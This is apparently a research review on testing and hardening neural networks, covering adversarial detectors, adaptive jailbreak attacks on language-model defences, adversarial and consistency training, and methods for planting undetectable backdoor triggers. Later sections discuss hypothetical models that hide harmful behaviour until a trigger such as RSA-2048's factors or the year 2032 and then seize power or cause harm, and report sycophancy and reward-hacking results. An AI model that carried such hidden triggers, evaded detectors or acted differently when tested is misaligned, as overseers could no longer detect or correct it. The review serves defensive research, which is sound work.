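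The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the operator does next. Blocking 10,000 ordinary requests to stop 95 attacks would annoy many users, but sending 1% of requests to a slower, more careful check might be practical.

### Attackers who know the detector

An adaptive attacker can add the detector's score to the search and look for an input that both causes a failure and scores below the alarm threshold. Such an input is harder to find than one that only causes a failure, and detection is worthwhile if finding one is hard enough.

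Xu and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. With no limit on the size of the change, the adaptive attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong answer counted, but many of the resulting images were unrecognisable. When they limited the change to 0.3 per pixel, the attack succeeded on only 1% of images. They did not test the attack on photographs, where far looser alarm thresholds give an attacker much more room to evade detection.

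Other detectors did worse. Carlini and Wagner examined ten of them in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and concluded that the properties other researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples were not intrinsic. Many of the detectors failed even when the attacker didn't know which defence was in use.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to doubt strong detection results. Suppose a detector answers correctly on a clean image. Suppose also that, on every image within a distance ε of it, the detector either answers correctly or rejects the image. Anyone could then use it to build a classifier that never rejects an image and is correct up to a distance of ε/2:

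1. Run the detector on the image that arrives. If it gives an answer, return that answer.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 for an image that it accepts, and return the answer for that one.

If the input image is within ε/2 of the clean image, the search will always find an image that the detector accepts, because the clean image is in range and is accepted. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean one, so the detector's answer on it must be correct.

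The search in step 2 would take far too long for a real neural network, so the classifier isn't practical. But it needs no more training data than the detector. Tramèr points to evidence that a shortage of data, not computing power, limits how robust classifiers can be. If so, a detector that works at distance ε should be about as surprising as a classifier that works at ε/2.

By this standard, the results claimed for 12 of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr checked implied classifiers far more robust than the best known. One detector's claimed accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% under changes of up to 2.9, counting rejected attacks as successes. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy under changes of up to 1.45, when the best known had 30%. For feature squeezing, another of the 12, the ImageNet results implied a classifier with 67% accuracy, when the best known had 54%.

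The argument doesn't prove that these claims are false, since a detector could be a real breakthrough. But Tramèr thinks the claims are more likely to be false, because most of the researchers tested their detectors only on fixed attacks. Some of the detectors later failed against stronger attacks.

The record for language models is similar. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences. Against most of them, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most had found attack success rates near zero. Zhang and colleagues then adapted an attack to each of four detectors that examine a model's internal signals. The detectors caught between 0% and 28% of the resulting jailbreaks on Llama 2 and none on Vicuna-7B. Most of these detectors don't measure sensitivity, but an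 attacker can try the same approach on any score they can compute or estimate.

### What a certificate still guarantees

The guarantee from randomized smoothing doesn't depend on what the attacker knows or how well they search, because the proof covers every change shorter than R. The operator runs a small risk of overestimating pA from the sampled copies, but can make this risk as small as they like by sampling more.

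The guarantee covers the area around the clean image, but the operator sees only the image that arrives. Tramèr's solution is to accept an image only if a certificate shows that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within ε/2 of it. Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image by at most ε, and the classifier is correct everywhere within ε/2 of the clean image. The midpoint between the two images is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier is correct there. If the altered image passes the check, it gets the same answer as the midpoint, so the operator either rejects the altered image or classifies it correctly.

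This protection reduces the number of ordinary images that get a correct answer. With Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier and its 0.5 radius, the operator could guard against changes of up to 1.0, but only 49% of ordinary images would get a correct answer. The operator would reject or misclassify the rest. A sticker or a rotation can easily change an image by more than 1.0, and the certificate doesn't cover reworded prompts.

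Defenders can also make the check unpredictable. When Xu and colleagues randomly varied the cut-off between black and white, the adaptive attack's success rate with unlimited changes fell from 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three different cut-offs at once raised it to 46.5%, but had to make larger and more obvious changes. Mizrahi and colleagues' adaptive attack on the patch-shuffling detector assumes that the attacker knows the shuffles, but an operator could draw new ones for each image.

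Researchers now test new detectors against adaptive attackers more often, and some of the 2026 results are encouraging. Lin and colleagues used two attacks to search for prompts that worked against both the model and the detector. The table shows the success rates for the stronger attack.

| Model | No detector | With detector, original attack | With detector, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 75% | 26% | 33% |
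| Llama 2 7B | 31% | 10% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 29% | 30% |

Adapting the attack helped only a little. However, neither attack follows gradients through the detector, so a stronger adaptive attack may exist. Even the original attack succeeded about a third to a half as often with the detector as without it.

Zhang and colleagues report that their own detector caught 76% of jailbreaks adapted to evade it on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna-7B, with false alarms on 4% to 5% of ordinary prompts. At each layer of the model, the detector ranks a set of harmless and harmful reference prompts by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt. It then checks whether the ranks of the nearest harmless prompts change unusually from layer to layer. The ranks have no useful gradient, so the adapted attack had to use a smooth approximation to them. This may explain some of the detector's apparent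 robustness, and an attack that searches without gradients might evade the detector more often.

If the Vicuna-7B figures are accurate, about 13% of the adapted jailbreaks both worked and escaped detection. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about eight on average and would trigger six or seven alarms before succeeding. For an ordinary user with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each prompt, the chance of six or more alarms in eight prompts is less than one in a million. Counting alarms by account could therefore overcome much of the base-rate problem. It would work less well against attackers who use a new account for each attempt or practise on their own copy of the model. It would also be unfair to users such as crime novelists, whose harmless prompts might trigger the detector repeatedly.

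## Training models to fail less under small changes

In *adversarial training*, a developer searches for failures while training the model and teaches it to answer correctly on the inputs the search finds. A detector is meant to catch inputs that cause failures, but it leaves the failures in place.

### One round of adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write adversarial training as one optimisation problem inside another:

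min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the network's weights, x is a training image with correct label y, S is the set of allowed perturbations, and L is the loss. The inner problem is to find the perturbation in S that increases the loss most, using projected gradient ascent. The outer problem is to find weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

For CIFAR-10, they allowed each colour value to change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. One round of training goes as follows:

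1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within the limit.
2. Run seven steps of projected gradient ascent on the loss, moving every colour value by 2 at each step and keeping it within 8 of the original.
3. Keep the correct labels, and compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the weights.
4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.
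5. Start again with the next batch, making new altered images because the network has changed.

A round needs eight gradient computations where ordinary training needs one, so it takes about eight times as long.

Step 4 treats the altered images as fixed, although changing the weights may make a different perturbation the worst one. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions. If one perturbation is clearly the worst, a small enough step that lowers the loss for that perturbation also lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks aren't smooth everywhere, and the search finds only an approximate maximum. In the experiments, the loss on altered images still fell steadily during training.

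Mądry and colleagues also restarted the inner search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different perturbations with very similar losses. Gradient-based attacks would therefore probably not find a perturbation with a much higher loss, though an isolated one could still exist.

An ordinary network of the same design classified 95.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The table shows the accuracy of the adversarially trained one.

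| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.3% |
| One-step attack | 56.1% |
| Seven-step attack | 50.0% |
| 20-step attack | 45.8% |
| Seven-step attack, built on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |

Training reduced ordinary accuracy by about eight percentage points, and the strongest attack still succeeded more than half the time. The results were much better on handwritten digits, with 98.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 89.3% under the strongest attack.

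Training a model to be robust can lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels that are each weakly correlated with the right class, averaging +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier that averages the pixels is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every pixel by 0.2 can reverse the sign of each pixel's average, which reduces accuracy to 0.1%. If the image also has one strong feature that indicates the right class 90% of the time and is too large for the attacker to reverse, adversarial training will make the classifier rely on that feature, and its accuracy will be 90% with or without an attack. In Robey's experiments on CIFAR-10, giving robustness more weight in training lowered accuracy on ordinary images and raised it under attack, for networks of two sizes.

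The protection is also specific to the perturbations used in training. Ford and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on images with severely altered contrast. It classified 55.3% of them correctly, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network.

### Gradient masking

A network can seem to resist small changes because the search for failures has stopped working. Researchers call this *gradient masking*. The network has become flat where the search measures its gradient, but the inputs that make it fail are as close as before.

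If a logistic model gives the right answer log-odds of 10 on some input and its weight vector has length 2, the nearest error is 5 units away. Multiplying all the model's weights and its constant by 20 raises the log-odds to 200 but doesn't move the boundary, so the nearest error is still 5 units away. The probability of the wrong answer is now about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, along with the gradient of the loss. A search that follows this gradient never leaves its starting point, and a tester might conclude that the model resists every attack. Random noise would give a more accurate picture, because with σ = 2, about 0.6% of noisy copies would be errors both before and after the rescaling.

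Ford and colleagues used noise in this way to test published defences for ImageNet classifiers, including reducing the number of colours, JPEG compression, and random resizing and padding. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already shown in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that these defences made gradients vanish without making the classifiers more robust. Ford and colleagues found that none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise either, whereas adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which other researchers had confirmed to work, did. The inventors of the failed defences could therefore have found the problem by adding noise to some images and counting the errors.

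The noise test can also reject a defence that works. The adversarially trained digit classifier described earlier resisted small adversarial changes but did worse in noise than an ordinary one. Good performance in noise also doesn't prove that adversarial examples are far away. Networks that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy images tolerated much more noise, but the distance to the nearest error grew less than with adversarial training.

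Testers can also check an attack by comparing it with stronger and weaker ones. In Mądry and colleagues' table, accuracy falls as the attack takes more steps, and attacks built on a separate copy of the network do worse than attacks on the network itself. If either pattern were reversed, the attack on the network itself would probably be failing. Another check is to allow changes so large that any classifier must fail. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than half of the full range can turn every image into the same grey square. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that still reported 70% accuracy with changes of up to 0.7 of that range, after testing only a one-step attack.

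Training against a weak search can also produce misleading results. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on large perturbations from a one-step attack, the networks learned to recognise the narrow set of images that the attack produces, but had no resistance to attacks with several steps.

### Human searchers and a very low failure rate

Human searchers don't need the gradient, and they can look for failures that no program can judge. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the research organisation Redwood Research used them in an early attempt to make a language model's failures extremely rare. The task was deliberately simple. A language model reads three sentences of a story and proposes a fourth. A classifier should block the proposal if it introduces an injury to any character, and it fails when it lets such a proposal through.

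The researchers began with a classifier trained on about 166,000 labelled snippets, mostly from fan fiction, then added failures to the training data in three rounds. First, contractors wrote snippets that described injuries but that the classifier scored as safe. GPT-3 then paraphrased these, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that also fooled the classifier. In the last round, contractors rewrote snippets using a tool for hill climbing by hand. It highlighted the words with the largest gradients, and clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the injury score. The contractors had to make sure the snippet still described an injury.

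The researchers set the final classifier to block any snippet with an injury score above 0.18%. This rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, but the story generator could generate another, and human raters saw almost no loss of quality. Among 100,033 random snippets, 2,447 contained an injury, and the classifier missed two of them.

Before adversarial training, the classifier also missed two, so nearly all of the measured reliability came from the strict threshold. A miss rate based on two events is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.01% to 0.3%. Showing that adversarial training had halved the rate would take more than a million labelled snippets for each classifier. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that methods like Webb and colleagues' multilevel splitting could measure such low rates more precisely.

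The difference showed up in how long it took to find a failure.

| Classifier | Average time with the tool | Average time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 13 minutes | 20 minutes |
| After all three rounds | 26 minutes | 44 minutes |

The remaining failures also tended to be milder or less direct. In one, a character in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her, which only implies that he has died. Most snippets that fooled the final classifier would also have fooled the earlier ones, so training probably removed some failures without creating many new ones.

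But 26 minutes is still a short time for a determined searcher, and the time depends on who is searching. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant injuries than the contractors had, partly because their strategies differed. The doubling shows that the failures these contractors knew how to look for had become harder to find, but it doesn't measure how many other kinds there were.

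### Perturbing activations

*Latent adversarial training* avoids the need to find a failing input at all. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into a first part f, which turns the input into activations, and a second part g, which turns the activations into an output. The perturbation goes in between:

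min over θ of Σ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

If a failure depends on an unusual pattern of activations, the search may be able to produce that pattern directly, even when nobody knows which words would produce it. But some of the patterns it finds may not correspond to any possible input, so the model may learn to resist changes that could never happen.

Casper and colleagues tested whether this protects against failures that were absent from training. On ImageNet, the method improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under 18 unfamiliar attacks by 68% more than adversarial training on pixels did. On Ziegler and colleagues' injury data, its advantage over perturbing word embeddings was only about 1%. In a text-generation test with planted triggers, it removed the triggers better than embedding perturbations did on one dataset and worse on the other. Every method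 they tried made the triggers more entrenched under some settings.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the search a specific goal, using one harmful reply and one refusal for each harmful request. The search perturbs the activations to make the harmful reply more likely, and the training step changes the weights so that the model refuses anyway. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) ran this method as a comparison, with 16 search steps for each perturbation and 500 training steps in total.

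The table shows Sheshadri and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B. The first column of figures is the average success rate across six kinds of attack. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training | Attack success | MMLU score | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.6% | 63.8% | 100% |
| Extra refusal training | 6.0% | 63.9% | 100% |
| Extra refusal training, with perturbed embeddings and activations | 1.8% | 61.3% | 99.8% |

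The last row combines two kinds of perturbation, so perturbing the activations may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers also estimate that, in some cases, most of the attacks their judge counted as successful had really failed. General knowledge declined only slightly.

On Llama 2, the combined method took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, while a method that searches for failing text during training took more than 6,000 times as much. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes a lighter version that avoids training all the model's weights.

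Low sensitivity to activation changes can be as misleading as a vanishing gradient. If a network doubled its activations at one layer and halved the weights applied to them, its answers would stay the same, but a perturbation of fixed size at that layer would have half the effect. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of these perturbations is hard to interpret, and they found that their results depended on the choice of layer. Attacking a model with real text, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, therefore gives better evidence of robustness than measuring its resistance to these perturbations.

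### Consistency training

In *consistency training*, the developer takes a prompt that the model handles well, adds something that shouldn't affect the answer, and trains the model to behave as it did before the addition. This needs no adversarial search. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared two ways of doing consistency training.

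The first trains on outputs. The model answers the clean prompt, and the developer saves this reply as y*. The loss is then

−log p(y* | altered prompt),

which is low when the altered prompt makes the model give the same reply. The second trains on activations. Its loss is the average squared difference between the activations on the altered prompt and the original model's activations on the clean one, over the tokens that both prompts share at the end.

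In their jailbreak experiments, the researchers kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when disguised. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on outputs cut the success rate of attacks in one benchmark from 67.8% to 2.9%. Across two benchmarks, the average success rate was 5.7% after training on outputs and 38.1% after training on activations. However, the model trained on outputs answered only 75.5% of harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with 88.3% for the model trained on activations. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding such prompts to the training data would reduce the problem.

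The method copies whatever the model does on the clean prompt, including its mistakes. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to misbehave and then applied several forms of consistency training. In models that exploited flaws in how their work was scored, training on outputs reduced this behaviour by an average of 48.5 percentage points. In sycophantic models, training on outputs increased sycophancy by 10.0 points, and training on activations increased it by 18.8. The sycophantic models already flattered users on clean prompts, so the saved replies taught them to do it more. Harmful compliance also rose in 489 of 494 runs, from almost zero to an average score of 0.113 out of 1. These models were artificial, and models that had already been through standard safety training showed almost no average increase in sycophancy.

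The results of consistency training also depend on what is kept consistent. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, which produced increasingly distressed replies when a user kept rejecting its answers. Consistency training on outputs almost eliminated this behavior, while three methods that train on internal signals made it worse.

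### Ignoring changes that should matter

All these methods reward a model for responding less to changes in its input. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model could learn to ignore too much, and *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) later found that this happens. The study gave two small open models multiple-choice questions with hints such as "I believe the answer is B" and compared four kinds of consistency training. One of the four, from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), rewards a model for choosing the hinted answer about as often as it would without the hint.

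Earlier evaluations of these methods had used only wrong hints, so a model that ignored every hint would have got a perfect score. Gupta and colleagues took questions that the models got wrong without a hint, and added either a correct hint or a wrong one. The models followed both kinds more than half the time before training, and far less often afterwards. The drop for correct hints was between two percentage points smaller and seven points larger than the drop for wrong hints, depending on the method. Training had taught the models to rely less on hints, but not to tell correct ones from wrong ones.

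The improvement also depended on where the hint appeared. In training, the hint always came before the question. When test questions also put it there, every method removed at least 80% of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints. When the hint came after the answer options, the two methods that train on internal signals removed only 14% to 28%. A tester who measured sensitivity only in the trained position would have greatly overestimated the improvement from these two methods.

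The mechanism behind the failures also remained after training. Earlier work had identified a few attention heads through which a hint influences the answer. Gupta and colleagues reset these heads to their values without the hint, which corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, much as it did in the original models. Their experiments cover only models that answer with a single letter, and larger models that reason before answering may learn to be more selective.

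Using the correct answers to choose the training targets did not solve the problem, because it preserved more of the response to wrong hints as well as correct ones. Gupta and colleagues point to a more promising approach by Wang and colleagues (2026), who used hints that were right half the time and rewarded the model only for correct answers. The resulting models still did well when the hint was right.

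Testers can apply the same idea by pairing each change that shouldn't affect the answer with one that should. On the earlier question of whether 91 is prime, a model that always says no passes the first test because a typo doesn't change its answer. It fails the second test, which replaces 91 with 97, because 97 is prime.

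## Failures that small changes do not reveal

Even well-chosen pairs of changes can't reveal a failure if none of the changes affects how close the model is to failing. Suppose a chatbot behaves well on every prompt except those that contain one exact string of 20 characters, each drawn at random from 64 symbols. There are 64²⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁶) possible strings, so a tester who tries them in random order would need about 7 × 10³⁵ attempts on average.

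A string with 19 of the 20 characters correct gets the same harmless reply as a string with none correct, so the tester can't tell that the first string is nearly right. If each correct character raised the failure probability, the tester could find the full string in at most 1,280 attempts by trying all 64 symbols at each position in turn and keeping the best.

### One exact string

A single artificial neuron can implement this trigger. It counts the correct characters, m, and outputs max(0, m − 19), which is 1 for the full string and 0 for anything less. Wherever m is below 19, small changes to the neuron's input don't change its output, so the gradient is zero. Multilevel splitting also fails, because no prompt scores between ordinary prompts and the failure. Even a tester who started from a string with 19 correct characters would have to find the one right replacement among 1,260.

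Random noise, which can expose failures hidden by gradient masking, doesn't help either, because it would have to produce the exact string.

A tester who can read the network's activations has a better chance, because m, the value before the neuron subtracts 19, rises with each correct character. The tester could search for inputs that raise m, if they could work out which part of the network to watch.

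### Triggers that the model does not store

A cryptographic hash function prevents even that search. It turns a text of any length into a hash, which is a number of fixed length, such as 256 bits. A computer can calculate the hash of a text quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to find a text with a chosen hash. Changing one character of the text produces an apparently unrelated hash.

Suppose a model calculates the hash of every prompt and fails when the first 100 bits are all zero. If the hash behaves like a random number, the failure rate is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. This is easy to calculate from the rule, but finding a failing prompt would take about 10³⁰ attempts. A prompt whose hash begins with 99 zeros is no better a starting point than any other, because every edit changes the whole hash. In a talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives hash functions as a theoretical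 case where searching for a failing input doesn't work.

The probability is harder to estimate if someone has chosen the target. Suppose an attacker picks a secret 20-character string and stores its hash in the model, which then fails on any string with that hash. A tester who treats the stored hash as an arbitrary 256-bit number would estimate a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance that a random 20-character string triggers the failure. But at least one of the 2¹²⁰ possible strings triggers it, so the true chance is at least 2⁻¹²⁰, nearly 10⁴¹ times higher. To estimate the chance correctly, the tester has to know how the attacker chose the hash.

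Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, has described a trigger that nobody can produce yet. A model could behave well until it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge, and then try to seize power. The model could check the factors with a single multiplication. Testers can't set off this failure early because nobody is known to have found the factors, but someone may well find them during the model's lifetime.

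| Trigger | What the model stores | Who can produce the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| An exact string | The string | The attacker, or anyone who finds it in the weights |
| A string with a given hash | The hash | The attacker |
| The factors of RSA-2048 | Their product | Nobody yet |

### Undetectable planted triggers

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a trigger that no efficient test can detect. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes how the trainer can do this with digital signatures if testers can only send inputs and see outputs. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The trainer adds a check to the model that changes its output if one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. The trainer can then use the secret key to turn any input into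 a trigger by changing it slightly, but anyone without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one trigger.

According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), this proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and nearly all of modern cryptography depends on them.

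Testers who can read the weights might notice a signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore developed other methods for two types of network with random weights and one hidden layer. In one type, the trainer draws the weights so that they vary slightly more along a secret direction with few non-zero entries. Moving an input along this direction changes the output. Detecting the change would require solving a version of sparse PCA, the problem of finding such a direction in high-dimensional data. Researchers believe this is infeasible. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the proof holds even if the testers also have the training data.

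These proofs do not directly apply to today's language models, because they compare a network's weights with a known random distribution, and nobody knows such a distribution for a trained model's weights. Hiding a trigger also doesn't guarantee that failures are hard to find. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in the other type of network, an attacker without the secret could efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples.

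Bogdanov and colleagues extend undetectable triggers to deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input into fewer numbers, the remaining layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a bounded range. The trainer can then choose a secret change that barely affects the output when added to any input. When they applied such a change to a picture of an ankle boot, the network's output changed much less than when they substituted a different boot.

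Here a large change to the input has too little effect, the reverse of the usual adversarial example, so measuring sensitivity to small changes would not reveal the failure. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without z can efficiently find a pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. Even with unlimited computing power, a tester who reads the weights could distinguish the dishonest trainer's network from an honest one with an advantage of only about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs, but the dishonest trainer knows how to produce them.

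Other researchers have built language models with triggers that no efficient tester can find, even with access to the weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* explains that these models carry out a cryptographic calculation within their layers. The method doesn't fully hide the calculation, so a tester might notice that the model has a trigger but be unable to find it.

### Triggers learned from examples

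Planting any of these triggers requires control of the weights or of the random numbers that produce the weights. Most research on planted triggers in language models instead studies *poisoning*, in which an attacker adds training examples that pair a trigger with the output the attacker wants. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoning can't give an attacker the advantage that a secret key gives in cryptography.

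Let V(x) be 1 if input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. In Kaneko's definition of poisoning, the rule V can affect training only through the labels on the attacker's examples. Suppose the attacker uses 2,000 labelled examples and gets a model that misses 1% of triggers and reacts to 2% of other inputs. A defender with 2,000 labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same training procedure and expect a model that predicts V with an error of at most about 2%. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule, including one based on a hash, if the defender couldn't feasibly learn it from examples.

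Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to recover the rule rose together. When recovering the rule required solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. In a separate experiment with rules of varying complexity, the defender needed about as many correctly labelled examples as the attacker.

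This is useful to a defender who already has some triggers. But if the trigger is one exact string, a single example reveals most of the secret, and the theorem doesn't help a tester find that example. Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights doesn't by itself provide representative triggers, and suggests getting them from deliberate attacks on the model or from investigations after an incident. When the labels came from an existing method for recovering triggers, the defender needed extra examples, and the number grew with the rule's complexity. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly or use a secret key to design the training inputs.

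Poisoning does not necessarily produce an exact trigger, even if the attacker wants one. Suppose every poisoned example contains the full 20-character string and no ordinary example contains any part of it. A model that reacts to the first four characters alone would make no errors on this data. A random search would then need about 17 million attempts on average, rather than the 7 × 10³⁵ needed for the full string. If the reaction grew with each correct character, hill climbing would work too.

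An attacker can make the trigger more exact by adding altered versions of the string to the training data and labelling them as ordinary. Kaneko's theorem doesn't determine how many altered triggers would still work, because it covers errors only on inputs from the distribution the attacker chose. A tester who has one trigger can check by deleting or replacing parts of it and measuring the failure probability each time. If partial triggers work, the same search could help find similar triggers in other models.

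None of this applies to a trigger that a model chooses for itself. Nobody knows the factors of RSA-2048, so nobody could put them into a training example. A model would have to adopt that trigger through its own planning, and it might use a calculator to check whether the numbers it is given multiply to RSA-2048.

### Estimating a probability without finding a failure

The Alignment Research Center's argument in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* has three premises: that search can't find some catastrophic failures, that a tester can still estimate the probability of these failures from the model's internal structure, and that training the model to lower this estimate can make it safer.

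Hash functions support the premise about search in theory. Hilton gives a more realistic example, in which a model checks on every input whether the year is 2032 yet and becomes harmful if the answer is yes. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles, but an intelligent model would probably detect other details that don't fit.

ARC argues that such a model would still make occasional mistakes about whether it was being tested. It would therefore fail more often in tests than a harmless model, even if both rates were far too low to measure by sampling. An estimate of the failure rate wouldn't have to be precise, because a harmless model would almost never produce a complex catastrophic plan by accident.

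ARC's simplest example of a structural estimate is a judge that reports a catastrophe only when an output is too large in 20 directions at once. Suppose the tester finds a feature inside the model that causes each of these, and each feature is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is

(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰.

Ten thousand ordinary inputs would be enough to measure each feature's frequency to within about 10%, and the product of the frequencies to within about 45%. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take more than 10⁴⁰ inputs. Wu and Hilton tested the same idea on small language models by recombining activations, using two parts instead of 20.

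### Following a distribution through the layers

ARC's general method is *layer-by-layer activation modelling*. It treats the model and the judge as one large network whose final output is yes or no:

1. Start with the reference distribution of inputs.
2. Calculate how the first layer changes this distribution.
3. Replace the result with the closest distribution of some simple type.
4. Repeat for each layer. The probability of "yes" at the end is the estimate.

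In one version, the simple type is a multivariate Gaussian distribution, defined by the average and spread of each activation and the correlation between each pair. This can badly misestimate the probability of extreme values. Suppose a neuron receives a number from a standard bell curve and turns negative values into zero, an operation called ReLU. The result has an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58. Under a bell curve with that average and standard deviation, the probability of exceeding 5 is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, but the true probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, more than 100 million times higher.

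Another version describes the activations as sums of features that vary independently. It learns these features by minimising average error, so it may leave out a feature that matters only in a catastrophe, such as how lethal a plan is. ARC considers finding a better measure of error a major open question.

ARC also believes that the layer-by-layer framework has fundamental flaws. One flaw is that it discards information about how the network computed its activations. Suppose h is a complicated function that returns 0 or 1 about equally often. One layer calculates h(x), and the next calculates h(x) again and checks that the two results match. They always match, but if the estimator can't determine how h depends on x, it treats the results as two independent coin flips and estimates a 50% probability that they match.

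Another problem is which combinations of activations the framework should allow. If it allows only those that real inputs produce, the estimate stays at zero unless the distribution includes a failing input, and finding one may be infeasible. If it allows others, it may predict that the network will sometimes fail an internal check that the network passes on every real input. ARC therefore suggests tracking properties such as averages and correlations directly, without requiring them to come from any possible distribution.

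If a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no method can give accurate estimates for every network in a reasonable time. ARC hopes to avoid this limit by using information about how training produced the network. Similarly, a tester could correct the earlier hash estimate by learning how the attacker chose the target.

### Training against the estimate

Developers could use such estimates in *relaxed adversarial training*, in which the searcher only has to describe a distribution in which some inputs might cause a failure, rather than find a failing input. In the process described by *Competing with sampling* (2025), a post on ARC's research, the searcher adjusts the distribution to raise the estimated probability of catastrophe, while training adjusts the model to lower it.

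For the model that waits for 2032, Hilton suggests that testers choose details they don't know at random, such as the name of the president in 2032. Suppose the article triggers the failure only if three details are right, and each random choice has a one in 1,000 chance of being right. Then only one article in a billion would trigger the failure. An estimator might still find three neurons that check these details and detect that the model becomes harmful when all three are active.

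Hilton also suggests describing a distribution by a property of its inputs, such as "texts whose hash begins with a long string of zeros". Nobody would have to produce such a text if the estimator could infer what the model would do with one.

David Matolcsi, who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) until January 2025, doubts that much of this will work. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, ARC recommends Matolcsi's posts.

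### Unknown correlations in real inputs

One of Matolcsi's objections is to the assumption of independence. Suppose a model fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about 8 prompts per trillion. If they always occur together, the rate is 2 in 10,000, or 25 million times higher. The actual rate depends on how people write prompts, so a tester can't find it by studying the model alone.

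ARC replies that the estimate only has to reflect what the model has learned about its inputs. Matolcsi considers this reasonable for a model that is planning to cause harm. But a model usually hasn't learned how often users will accidentally provoke it, so the estimates wouldn't help much in predicting ordinary misbehaviour.

Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives a more developed answer. It proposes learning about real inputs from samples, but analysing the model without assuming that it will behave the same way on untested inputs. Training may have shaped the model's weights to deceive people, but nothing has shaped users' mix of homework and relationship questions to do so. This answers the concern about deception, but it doesn't give testers more data on rare combinations. With 10,000 prompts, they still can't tell whether three rare properties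 occur together in one prompt per million or one per hundred billion.

In the comments on Matolcsi's post *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one ARC researcher agreed that any realistic use of the method would have to deal with regularities in real data. According to a later comment from 2026, ARC now separates this problem from the analysis of the network itself. For example, if a model plays chess against a known opponent, ARC wants to calculate, without playing any games, how much losing the queen lowers the model's chance of winning. Real prompts would require an additional model of the data.

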